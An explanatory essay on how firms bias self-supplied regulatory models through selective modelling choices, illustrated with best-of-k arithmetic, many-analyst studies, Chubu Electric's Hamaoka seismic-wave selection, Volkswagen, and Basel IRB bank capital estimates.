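# How self-supplied models are gamed through permitted assumptions

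## How can a model be gamed without a false number?

Many regulators judge a firm partly by a model that the firm itself built. A bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, and that estimate helps determine how much capital it needs, meaning funding from shareholders, who absorb losses first. A nuclear operator calculates how hard an earthquake could shake its plant, and the regulator uses the calculation to decide whether the plant may run. Carmakers supply measurements that go into the official emissions figures for their cars. The developer of a carbon-offset project sells credits for emissions the project is supposed to have prevented, based on its own forecast of how much forest would have disappeared without the project. These are all self-supplied models, and the builder's permission, costs or credits depend on the result.

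Regulators let firms do the modelling themselves, while reserving the right to check it, for practical reasons. The bank holds the repayment history of every loan it has made, and the operator employs the engineers who know the plant. A regulator with a small staff could not rebuild such models for every firm it oversees. It could impose one fixed formula on all of them, but a crude formula would treat careful and reckless lenders alike.

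The party with the best information also has the strongest interest in the answer. A lower default estimate frees capital that the bank can lend. A lower estimate of ground shaking can spare an operator years of reinforcement work. A forecast of greater forest loss gives an offset developer more credits to sell.

A firm can get its favourable number by falsification, meaning a false input, a false result, or a false account of how it obtained the result. It can also get there through permitted assumptions, the modelling choices that the rules or accepted practice allow, whatever the firm's motive for making them. These come in four kinds:

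- Data window, the stretch of past records from which the firm estimates the model. A bank estimates defaults from years in which the economy grew.
- Parameter estimate, the value the firm gives to a quantity that the evidence fixes only within a range. An offset developer takes the higher of two published figures for the carbon in a hectare of forest.
- Excluded scenario, an event the firm leaves out as too unlikely or irrelevant. A nuclear operator omits earthquakes on a fault that it judges inactive.
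- Simplification, a cruder stand-in for something the firm could have modelled in detail. A carmaker measures one car and lets it represent a whole family of similar versions.

The four categories overlap, though this matters little. A bank that drops the years of a financial crisis, for example, has both chosen a data window and excluded a scenario. In all four, the firm has several acceptable answers and is free to submit any one of them. Selective choice means picking an answer because of the result it gives, without saying so.

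### The arithmetic of picking the lowest

Take a bank that needs the probability of default (PD) for a group of borrowers, which is the chance that one of them fails to pay within a year. Suppose that competent analysts, each making reasonable choices, would produce estimates that scatter around 1.0% in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. A bank that settles its choices in advance and runs the model once is as likely to come out too high as too low. A bank that runs k versions and submits the lowest can expect to submit

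expected lowest estimate = μ − σ × m(k)

Here μ is the mean of the defensible estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The formula for the minimum uses a maximum because the normal distribution is symmetrical, so the lowest draw is on average as far below the mean as the highest is above it. The expected maximum is m(k) = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. For 20 versions, m(k) is about 1.87, and 1.0 − 0.15 × 1.87 gives 0.72%. The bank then forecasts 72 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, while the mean of the defensible estimates implies 100.

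| Versions tried (k) | m(k) | Expected lowest PD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.92% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.72% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.62% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.51% |

The expected bias grows quickly with k at first and then very slowly, since m(k) can never exceed √(2 ln k). Trying ten versions gives the bank nearly half the expected bias of trying a thousand. The width of the scatter, σ, matters more than the number of versions. Halving k from 20 to 10 shrinks the expected bias from 0.28 points to 0.23, whereas halving σ shrinks it to 0.14. A firm therefore gains most where the rules leave the most room for disagreement, and it doesn't need much computing to do so.

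An estimate of 0.72% doesn't look wrong on its own. An honest analyst who ran the model once would get a result that low or lower about 3% of the time, and a reviewer who accepted anything within two standard deviations of the mean (0.70% to 1.30%) would pass it. The bank also doesn't have to fix the number of tries beforehand. If it stops at the first estimate below 0.85%, on average it needs about six attempts and ends up with 0.77%.

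The model is crude, and the bias could be smaller or larger than its estimate. Twenty versions that share most of their choices are not independent draws, and if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the expected lowest figure rises to about 0.80%. The normal curve is also least reliable far from the centre, so the bottom row of the table deserves little weight. Finally, the formula measures bias against the centre of the defensible range, which may be wrong.

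### The same problem in science

Scientists have met this problem in their own work and have measured it more carefully than regulators have. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions a researcher makes while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more observations, which ones to exclude and which variables to control for. Psychologists conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive, which means declaring an effect where none exists. The paper reports how often at least one of several ordinary analyses produced a false positive at that threshold in 15,000 simulated samples of pure noise.

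Being free to choose between two outcome measures, or their average, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group when the first test found no significant effect raised it to 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to control for gender raised it to 11.7%, and being free to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who used all four freedoms found a "significant" effect in 60.7% of the samples. This matters for regulated models because a firm usually chooses its data window, parameters, scenarios and simplifications together.

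To show that this could happen with real people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 undergraduates listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to a neutral tune. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference. The participants were real, the statistical methods were legitimate and the reported figures were true, but the report left out the flexible choices that had produced those figures. The study is a close scientific counterpart to the bank's 0.72%.

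Gelman and Loken (2013) accept in *The garden of forking paths* that few analysts try twenty versions of an analysis, and they regret that words like "fishing" suggest otherwise. They distinguish a researcher who runs many tests and reports the best from one who runs a single test but would have run a different one had the data looked different. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem set in a health-care or a military context. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, she can explain that women are more sensitive to context. Either way she runs one analysis and reports it sincerely, yet the chance of a false positive is far above 5%.

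The same thing can happen in a bank. An analyst notices that one bad year pushes the PD up, looks for a reason to call that year unrepresentative, and finds a decent one, perhaps that the bank has since tightened its lending. If the year had been mild, she would never have looked. On paper k equals 1, but the estimate is still biased.

Many-analyst studies try to measure how widely defensible answers can vary by giving separate teams the same data and the same question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The estimated odds ratios (1.0 means no difference) ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31.

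That range overstates the disagreement somewhat, since 26 of the 29 estimates lie between 0.89 and 1.48, and the highest had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Still, the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and the choice could matter. Some controlled for a player's club and league, although the data listed the player's club and league at the time of collection, not when the referee showed the card. One team leader suspected that controlling for them explained some of the null results, and the teams argued over whether doing so was defensible.

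Silberzahn and colleagues found that results varied about as much among the more expert teams as among the rest, and that specialists' confidence in a method was unrelated to the size of the effect it produced. Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, got a similar result from 174 teams in ecology, who studied nestling growth in blue tits and seedling numbers among eucalyptus trees. Analyses far from the average were no more likely to receive poor peer reviews than those close to it.

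These projects may have picked unusually contentious data. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, in which at least five analysts reanalysed each of 100 published studies from a stratified random sample. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% of the effect sizes they could compare fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. The disagreement about size is more worrying for a regulated model, because capital requirements and carbon credits depend on the size of a number, not just its sign.

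None of this tells us σ for a bank or a power plant. Regulators' rules narrow the choices that a social scientist would have, though by how much will differ from one field to the next. What the studies do establish is that careful people with the same data can differ widely without anyone making a mistake. (AI analysts scatter too, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found when they reran the red-card question.)

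### Motive and effect

Most of those analysts had no stake in the answer, but a firm does, and that stake can bias its number in several ways. A manager may deliberately order twenty versions and file the lowest. Half-conscious bias is probably more common, though that is a guess. An analyst who gets 1.2% suspects an error and rechecks the data, but if she gets 0.8% she moves on to the next task. Each correction she makes may be right, but she looks only for errors that make the number too high. Simmons and colleagues point to a large psychological literature on how readily people reach justifiable conclusions that suit them, and they don't regard the result as malice.

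An optimistic analyst can understate the PD without comparing any results. Suppose the PD depends on five separate two-way choices, each of which moves it up or down by 0.067 percentage points, so that the overall standard deviation is again 0.15. An analyst who believes that the bank lends better than its past record shows, and so takes the favourable option 70% of the time instead of half, will submit a PD of 0.87% on average. She builds only one model and believes in every part of it. This may not strictly be selective choice, since she never picks an option for its result, but the bank still ends up with too little capital.

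There is limited evidence on how strongly analysts' wishes affect their results in practice. In the red-card study, the teams' initial beliefs correlated only weakly with their results (0.14, which with 29 teams is statistically indistinguishable from zero). Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, found a clearer pattern in 1,253 statistical models from 71 teams that tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Teams in favour of immigration tended to produce more positive estimates than teams opposed to it, and five design decisions accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

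In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl argue that Borjas and Breznau coded their variables in a way that effectively excluded 80 data points that contradicted their hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant once those points are restored. Borjas and Breznau deny the error and stand by their conclusion in their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). The dispute is itself about coding and weighting choices, so it seems wise not to rely on the finding.

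One comparison in the 100-study project is closer to a firm's situation, because the original authors generally needed a publishable result. They reported a mean effect of 0.73 standard deviations, against 0.49 in the reanalyses. Selection would produce such a gap, but Aczel and colleagues caution that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both.

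Motive matters when a regulator decides whom to punish, but it matters much less for how far the number is off, because the formula for the lowest of k does not include intent. A regulator can also infer little about motive from a single submission, since 0.72% could come from a cynical search, a hopeful analyst or an honest first run that happened to land low. What the firm tells its regulator about how it chose is a separate matter. The earthquake simulations for Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant became a case of suspected falsification because of what the regulator was told about that choice.

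## Where does selective choice become falsification?

Hamaoka, on the coast of central Japan, is Chubu Electric Power's only nuclear plant. It stands where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough, and Chubu shut it down in 2011 at the government's request after the Fukushima disaster. To restart Units 3 and 4, the company had to show Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that they could withstand the design-basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the site should expect. Chubu applied for Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015, and it supplied its own earthquake simulations, using a contractor.

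Chubu used the stochastic Green's function method, which simulates a large earthquake by combining the motions of many small ones. Engineers fix the size and depth of the fault, and random numbers fill in details that nobody can know, such as exactly where the waves start. Each set of random numbers gives a different "wave", a simulated record of the shaking. All of these waves are valid outputs of one model, but some are much gentler than others, and the engineers who check the plant's design need one for each scenario.

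At a review meeting on 18 January 2019, Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 waves with different random numbers and took the one closest to their average as the "representative wave". It measured closeness by comparing response spectra, which show how hard a wave would shake structures with different natural rates of vibration. Over the whole review, Chubu submitted 225 representative waves, one for each case it studied.

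### What Chubu actually did

Chubu Electric described two other methods in its interim report of March 2026, *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書*. Its staff were using Method 1 by 2012 at the latest. They generated many sets of 20 waves (the report gives 100 sets as an example), found the representative wave of each set and picked the one they wanted. The contractor's reports omit the rejected waves, so Chubu could not reconstruct how its staff had made each choice.

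Method 2 began in 2018, after the NRA demanded harsher assumptions. On 11 May, the NRA told Chubu to include an earthquake on A-17, a fault near the plant, and to assume that faults around the site could rupture closer to the surface than the 8 km Chubu had used. Chubu changed the depth to 5 km and had to rerun its simulations. This time, Method 1 produced no representative wave that suited its staff. They loaded every wave, 2,000 in the report's example, into a spreadsheet, kept those that fitted within a design limit they had already drawn up, and chose one. They then picked 19 others from the same pool so that the chosen wave would be the closest to the average.

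The staff skipped Method 1 for scenarios in which an earthquake on the plate boundary also sets off a nearby fault, because they expected very strong shaking. They also cleared the chosen wave with the engineers responsible for the plant's equipment and buildings before adopting it. This undermined the wave's purpose, which was to test those engineers' design.

Chubu's documents confirmed 105 cases of Method 1 and three of Method 2, although staff told investigators that they had used Method 2 in about 80 cases. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRA's inspectors later found Chubu had asked its contractor to select favourable waves from pools of more than 1,000, and in some cases nearly 30,000. In September 2026 a committee of outside lawyers concluded that at least 208 of the 225 cases involved improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, according to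 Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee lacked the documents to judge the other 17, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

### Warnings, discovery and aftermath

In August 2018 someone in Chubu's civil engineering department pointed out that the review documents did not explain how the company selected its representative waves. Colleagues later questioned Method 2 and repeatedly urged the department to write down what it was really doing, but nobody changed the documents. Senior management dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

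The committee found no order from senior management to cheat, but it found that executives had berated the civil engineers over delays from 2017 onwards, as Jiji Press' *「経営層が審査遅延を叱責」* describes, and that this contributed to a policy of not disclosing anything the NRA might question. In 2019 Satoru Katsuno, then president, heard that staff did not intend to deal properly with an internal complaint. The committee did not find that he actively approved of this, but it thought he should have been more careful. It also described employees who believed they were doing the right thing.

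In September 2023, after about nine years of review, the NRA broadly accepted a design-basis ground motion of 1,200 gal (1,200 cm/s², a little more than the acceleration due to gravity). It learned of the manipulation only in February 2025, from a whistleblower, and began questioning Chubu that May. After the first meeting, Chubu's staff assured the company's president that they could explain the matter technically. In October the NRA asked for the contractor's original reports, and on 18 December Chubu admitted using both methods. Chubu told the public on 5 January 2026.

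The NRA halted its review and ordered Chubu to explain itself. In July its inspectors reported that Chubu had rewritten data connected with 69 of the 225 cases after the questioning began. "I feel there was malicious intent," NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka said. When the committee's report was published on 14 September, Chubu announced that it would withdraw both applications and that its president and chairman would resign. It still intends to reapply. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that on 26 November the company submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives. It asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay and required a former head of the civil engineering department to return half of two years' salary.

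How much the selection understated the shaking is still unclear. In March, Chubu had not yet established what ground motion its promised procedure would have produced. The head of its nuclear division, Tetsuya Toyoda, said in January that there had probably been an intention to make the motion look smaller, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Kamisawa Chihiro, writing for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, guesses in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026) that staff wanted to avoid going far above 1,200 gal, even under harsher assumptions. That guess is consistent with Chubu's own description of keeping waves that fitted a limit.

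### An invented example

An example with invented numbers, not Hamaoka's data, helps show why the two methods differ so much. Suppose we describe each wave only by its peak acceleration, and the model's peaks are normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 100 gal.

An operator that follows the promised procedure once will submit a wave with a peak close to 1,000 gal. The average of 20 waves varies from set to set by only about 22 gal (100 divided by the square root of 20), and the wave nearest that average varies by about 24. If the operator repeats the procedure 50 times and keeps the lowest representative, the best-of-k arithmetic from the bank example gives 1,000 − 24 × 2.25, or about 946 gal, so Method 1 lowers the peak by about 5%. Another 50 sets would lower it by only 6 gal more.

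Method 2 gets around the averaging that limits Method 1. About 2.3% of waves fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a pool of 1,000 holds about 23 waves below 800, enough to fill a set of 20. Those waves average about 763, and the operator can submit a wave near that value as the "representative", about 24% below the honest figure. With a pool of 30,000, the operator could fill the set with waves below 700.

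A set of only extreme waves might look odd because they would be unusually close together. A more careful operator could choose a wave near 850 and 19 others around it whose spread looks ordinary, and a pool of 1,000 would have just about enough low waves for that. An honest set would average 850 or less roughly once in a hundred billion attempts, but a reviewer who sees only the 20 submitted waves cannot know this. If she ran one fresh set, she would almost certainly get an average above 900 and question the submission.

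Real waves differ in three directions and across many frequencies, so a real check would be harder than this. Still, on 24 November 2026 the Communist lawmaker Kotaro Tatsumi asked the NRA to run its own analyses to prevent a repeat, and the regulator declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026) in his party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

### Where the lie was

Every wave in the invented example is a valid output of the model, and so are the waves that Chubu selected. The case still counts as falsification because the company gave a false account of how it selected them. NRA commissioner Koshun Yamaoka took a similar view in January, when he compared Chubu's conduct to fabrication or falsification in research.

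Method 2 clearly contradicted what Chubu had told the NRA. The company said that it took the wave nearest the average, but it had chosen the wave first and then arranged an average around it. Method 1 is less clear-cut. Chubu could have argued that its description was literally true, since the set it submitted did contain 20 waves with different random numbers, and the representative was the closest to their average. But anyone who heard that description would assume that there had been one set, not a hundred. In November 2025, after rereading the contractor's reports, Chubu's own engineers told the compliance department that they could not give the NRA a reasonable explanation for Method 1.

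Chubu's case comes close to testing whether selective choice is falsification when the company has never promised a procedure. Chubu's chronology dates its explanation of the procedure to January 2019, and a few months earlier its staff were complaining that the documents didn't describe the selection. By then 70 of the 225 waves had reached their final version. If Chubu had given no earlier explanation, using Method 1 for those waves was undisclosed selection at the time, and became part of a false account only in 2019, when the company described a method it had not followed. It then let the NRA rely on all 225 waves in 2023.

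Even without a promise, Chubu would not have been entirely blameless. Calling a wave "representative" is a claim about how it compares with the others. In Method 2, Chubu went further by displaying its chosen wave with 19 others. Anyone looking at that chart would take the 19 to be a fair sample of what the model produces, so the chart would have given a false account even if Chubu had said nothing about procedure.

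Suppose instead that the rules had asked only for "a wave produced by the model", and that Chubu had submitted the gentlest of 1,000 waves and called it "the wave we selected". This would have been selective choice but not falsification, and much of the blame would belong to whoever wrote the rules. Selective choice becomes falsification when a firm leads the regulator to believe something false about how it got the number, through what it says or shows.

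To some extent, this definition rewards firms for saying as little as possible, and Chubu's staff seem to have understood that. But a regulator can remove this advantage by asking how many versions the firm ran and how it chose among them. The firm must then disclose the selection, refuse to answer or lie.

### Two cases with false evidence

Volkswagen deceived regulators more directly, by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency alleged that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in March 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

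Volkswagen's test readings were accurate, but the cars were running in a mode that customers would hardly ever experience. Carmakers can also lower their official figures through permitted test allowances, but US law explicitly bans "defeat devices" like Volkswagen's software, which the company hid from regulators. An honest draw could have produced any of the waves Chubu selected, but no honest test of a Volkswagen as its owner would drive it could have produced the laboratory result.

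C-Quest Capital, a US developer of carbon-offset projects, distributed efficient cookstoves in poorer countries and sold credits for the emissions the stoves avoided. The number of credits depended partly on surveys of households that received them. In October 2024 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and its former head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami, with fraud. Prosecutors alleged that the two helped manipulate survey data to make the projects seem to cut emissions more than they did. The former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, which had reported the matter itself.

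As of October 2024, the charges against Newcombe and Goswami were unproven allegations, and the court docket will show any later developments. If the allegations are true, the deception did not depend on selective choice. A developer can also inflate its credits without altering survey data, by using generous default factors that the rules allow.

### From judgement to falsification

The bank from the invented PD example could end up at any point on the scale below.

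| Step | What the firm does | The bank's version |
|---|---|---|
| Honest judgement | Chooses on the merits, and discloses the choice if it matters | Settles its choices in advance and files 1.0% |
| Undisclosed selection | Picks a valid result because it is favourable, and keeps quiet about the selection | Runs 20 versions and files the lowest, 0.72% |
| False account of method | Submits a valid result but misleads the regulator about how it got there | Files 0.72% and states that it ran one version |
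| False data | Submits an input or a result that is itself untrue | Deletes defaults from its loan records |

Chubu's conduct falls mainly in the third row, though its early use of Method 1 may belong in the second. The rewriting of data after May 2025 is closer to the fourth. The Volkswagen case and the C-Quest allegations also belong in the fourth row.

In 40 of the 225 Hamaoka cases, Chubu reasonably reused the random numbers from a related case, for instance to see what happened if the fault released more stress. New random numbers would have mixed the effect of the extra stress with the effect of chance. But in 35 of those 40 cases, the random numbers came from a case that Chubu had settled by Method 1, according to its summary slides, *報告の概要* (2026). Reusing them, though sound in itself, could therefore carry over a bias from the earlier case.

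The rows are ordered by how dishonest each case is, not by how much harm it does. The hypothetical operator that repeats its procedure 50 times and claims to have run it once has lied to its regulator, but its number is about 5% too low. The bank that runs 20 versions without disclosing this hasn't lied, but its estimate is 28% below the centre of the defensible range.

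## How can banks lower their measured risk within the rules?

The bank in the invented example files a PD of 0.72% instead of 1.0%, and what it gains depends on how its regulator turns a PD into capital. Since 2007, many large banks have used the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which the bank estimates how risky each loan is and a fixed formula converts those estimates into a capital requirement. The approach is part of Basel II, a set of standards from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries. National authorities write these standards into their own rules.

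The formula produces a risk weight, the percentage of a loan used to calculate how much capital the bank needs. The basic minimum is 8% of the weighted total, so a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% needs €8 million of capital. Banks on the simpler standard approach use fixed risk weights. Under Basel II, the weight was 100% for the unsecured part of a loan to a company without an external credit rating. An IRB bank can get a weight well below 100% if it reports a low enough PD.

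### From a default estimate to capital

The formula uses four numbers for each loan: the PD; the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the money owed that the bank will not recover if the borrower defaults; the amount the borrower will owe at that point; and the loan's maturity M in years. All IRB banks estimate PDs. Those on the "advanced" version also estimate LGDs, while those on the "foundation" version use supervisors' standard values.

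For a loan to a large company, the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the capital requirement per euro lent, K, as follows (slightly rearranged here):

K = [LGD × Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

R = 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

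Φ is again the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula assumes that a company defaults when its assets lose too much value, and Φ⁻¹(PD) expresses how large a fall that would take. R measures how closely the company's assets follow the general economy. The large Φ term gives the chance that the company defaults in a year when the economy is so bad that such a year should occur only once in a thousand years.

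Multiplying this stressed PD by the LGD gives the loss in the terrible year. The formula subtracts the ordinary expected loss, PD × LGD, because banks are supposed to cover that from provisions and the interest they charge. The last factor adjusts for the length of the loan, since longer loans are riskier. The risk weight is 12.5 × K, where 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%.

Here is the calculation for a corporate loan of €100 million with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years:

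| | PD of 1.0% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the economy, R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Stressed PD | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss beyond the expected loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity factor | 1.260 | 1.334 |
| Capital requirement, K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital needed | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

The results agree with the Basel table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which lists 92.32% and 69.61%. Halving its PD saves the bank €1.82 million of capital, about a quarter of the requirement and enough to back another €33 million of loans with the same reported PD. The invented bank's PD of 0.72% gives a risk weight of about 81%, so an estimate that is 28% too low cuts its capital by about 12%.

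The curve is steepest for the safest borrowers. In the Basel table, lowering a PD from 2% to 1% cuts the risk weight by a fifth, but lowering it from 0.10% to 0.05% cuts it by a third. Taking 0.05 points off a PD of 0.10% saves 10 points of risk weight, while taking the same amount off a PD of 1% saves only about 2. A bank therefore gains most from small errors on companies that almost never default, and those are also the errors that its records are slowest to expose. (The Basel Committee no longer accepts a PD below 0.05% for corporate loans.)

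### Where the bank has room to choose

The formula is fixed, but banks have considerable discretion over its inputs. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, explain that a PD model for companies typically relates past defaults to accounting figures such as debt and profits. It can also include judgements about a firm's management or competitive position. Loan officers can override results they think unreasonable, but a supervisor may ask for a new model if they do so too often. Many banks have more than 100 risk models, which together contain thousands of parameters.

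A bank can also lower its estimated default rate through its choice of years. Suppose 0.6% of its borrowers defaulted in each of five mild years and 2.0% in each of two bad ones. The average is 1.0% over all seven years but 0.6% over the mild years alone. Basel II required at least five years of data, so the mild years would meet the minimum. It also required a long-run average, which gave supervisors grounds to object if a bank left out the bad years.

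An LGD is simpler to exploit because K is proportional to it. A bank that lowers its LGD from 45% to 36% needs 20% less capital, whatever the PD. The LGD is meant to reflect a downturn, when collateral sells for less. The Basel Committee considered imposing a formula to convert an average LGD into a downturn one, but decided that banks' methods were still evolving too much for a single rule. Researchers at the Federal Reserve estimated that the bank with the highest LGDs in their data would need twice as much capital for the same portfolio as the bank with the lowest. They also pointed out that the true LGD may differ between banks, because some lenders may be better at recovering their money.

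### How the window moves a trading-risk figure

Banks also trade bonds, shares and derivatives, and they measure the risk of these positions with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. One common method is to calculate what the current portfolio would have gained or lost on each day in a window of past data. With a window of 1,000 days, the 1% VaR is roughly the tenth-worst result.

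Suppose the portfolio would have lost 5% on each of 15 days during a market panic about 300 trading days ago. On all other days, its results scatter normally around zero with a standard deviation of 1%. In a 1,000-day window, the ten worst days all come from the panic, so the 99% VaR is 5%. A 250-day window excludes the panic, so the VaR is the third-worst loss (1% of 250 is 2.5 days, rounded up), which will be about 2.3%. For a portfolio worth €1 billion, the bank can report either €50 million or €23 million, depending on the window it chooses, without changing its positions or data.

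Both windows would have satisfied the international rules in force before the financial crisis, which required at least one year of data. The rules based capital on the loss over ten days, which a bank could estimate by multiplying the daily loss by √10, and then multiplied the result by at least three. The capital requirement would be about €474 million with the long window and about €221 million with the short one.

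A short window can be reasonable, because last year's price swings are often a better guide to next week than those of four years ago. It can also raise a bank's measured risk. If the panic had lasted eight days and happened 100 days ago, the short window would give 5%, while the long one would give about 2.9%, since only eight of its ten worst days would come from the panic. A bank that always uses the same window will look too safe in some years and too risky in others. Its measured risk is biased downward when it picks the window after seeing which one is favourable, or when it adopts a short window during a long calm and finds reasons to keep it. In 2009 the Basel Committee removed much of this advantage by making banks add a second VaR, estimated from a year of severe stress.

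### Estimates that count and estimates that don't

A low PD alone is not evidence of gaming, because the borrower may be safe. Researchers could test for gaming in Germany because banks there moved their loans to the IRB approach in stages, as supervisors approved the model behind each portfolio. For several years, the same bank therefore reported PDs that determined its capital for some loans but had no effect on it for others. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups at 45 banks from 2008 to 2012, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

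Where the PD had no effect on capital, it averaged 2.62%, and 2.17% of loans defaulted within the following year. Where it did affect capital, it averaged 1.76%, and 2.59% defaulted. In the second group, the average PD was 0.8 percentage points below the default rate, which is within the range of 0.5 to 1 points that Behn and colleagues reported in their 2016 working paper. The averages and default rates here come from the revised version, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022.

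The recession in these years probably explains only part of the shortfall. PDs based on earlier experience will usually be too low in a recession, and the shortfall shrank from 1.5 points in 2008 to 0.3 in 2010 as the economy recovered. But the banks' other PDs had no shortfall during the same recession, and the PDs that affected capital were too low on average in all five years.

The two groups might also have contained different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from at least two banks, one of which had moved its loan to the IRB approach while another had not. A PD describes the firm, not the loan, so both banks were estimating the same quantity in the same year. The PDs that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower than the other banks' PDs for the same firms. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting for that difference would raise the capital requirement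 by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The shortfall was also greatest where the formula rewards it most. Behn and colleagues sorted the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD and worked out the capital needed for every €100 of unsecured lending, first from the reported PDs and then from the actual default rates:

| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital from reported PDs | Capital from actual defaults |
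|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

They estimate that, over the whole sample, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for unsecured lending, an increase of 76%. The lowest group accounts for €24.4 billion of that.

Some of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest. When estimates contain random errors, the lowest ones tend to be too low, so defaults in the bottom group will exceed the reported PDs. The highest ones tend to be too high, so defaults in the top group should fall short of the reported PDs, but they were 1.2 times as high. Random error can therefore explain part of the slope, but not why defaults exceeded the reported PDs in all four groups.

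Two other results bear on motive. For the same firm in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower PDs. Banks also charged more interest on the IRB loans (8.8% on average, against 7.9% on the others), which suggests that they knew about risks that their PDs left out. The register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts, for a much smaller set of loans. This makes the interest rates weaker evidence than the defaults.

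Most of the understated risk was in new lending. For IRB loans made in the year after the reform, PDs understated defaults by about 0.8 points more in 2009, and by 1 point more in 2010, than for IRB loans made in the year before it. The banks don't seem to have lowered their PDs when a portfolio moved to the new approach, a change that a supervisor would have noticed. A bank needs permission to alter an approved model, but some of the model's inputs are matters of opinion. If loan officers no longer have a reason to record their doubts about a firm's managers, the model's estimates will be too optimistic even though no one has changed the model.

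The low PDs could have a more innocent explanation. If five banks honestly estimate the PD of the same firm, the one with the lowest estimate offers the cheapest loan and wins the business. The register will contain the lowest of the five estimates, which by the best-of-k formula is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, even though no bank deliberately chose a low one. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, though they think the interest rates are evidence against it, and they say explicitly that they aren't accusing the banks of outright fraud. Their study gives strong evidence that PDs were too low when capital depended on them, but weaker evidence that anyone intended it.

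### Different banks, same loan

Several banks make a syndicated loan together, and each has to estimate the same borrower's probability of default (PD). *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that within US syndicates, banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. The earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found that banks' average PDs for a portfolio differed by up to 1 percentage point. That difference could improve the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%.

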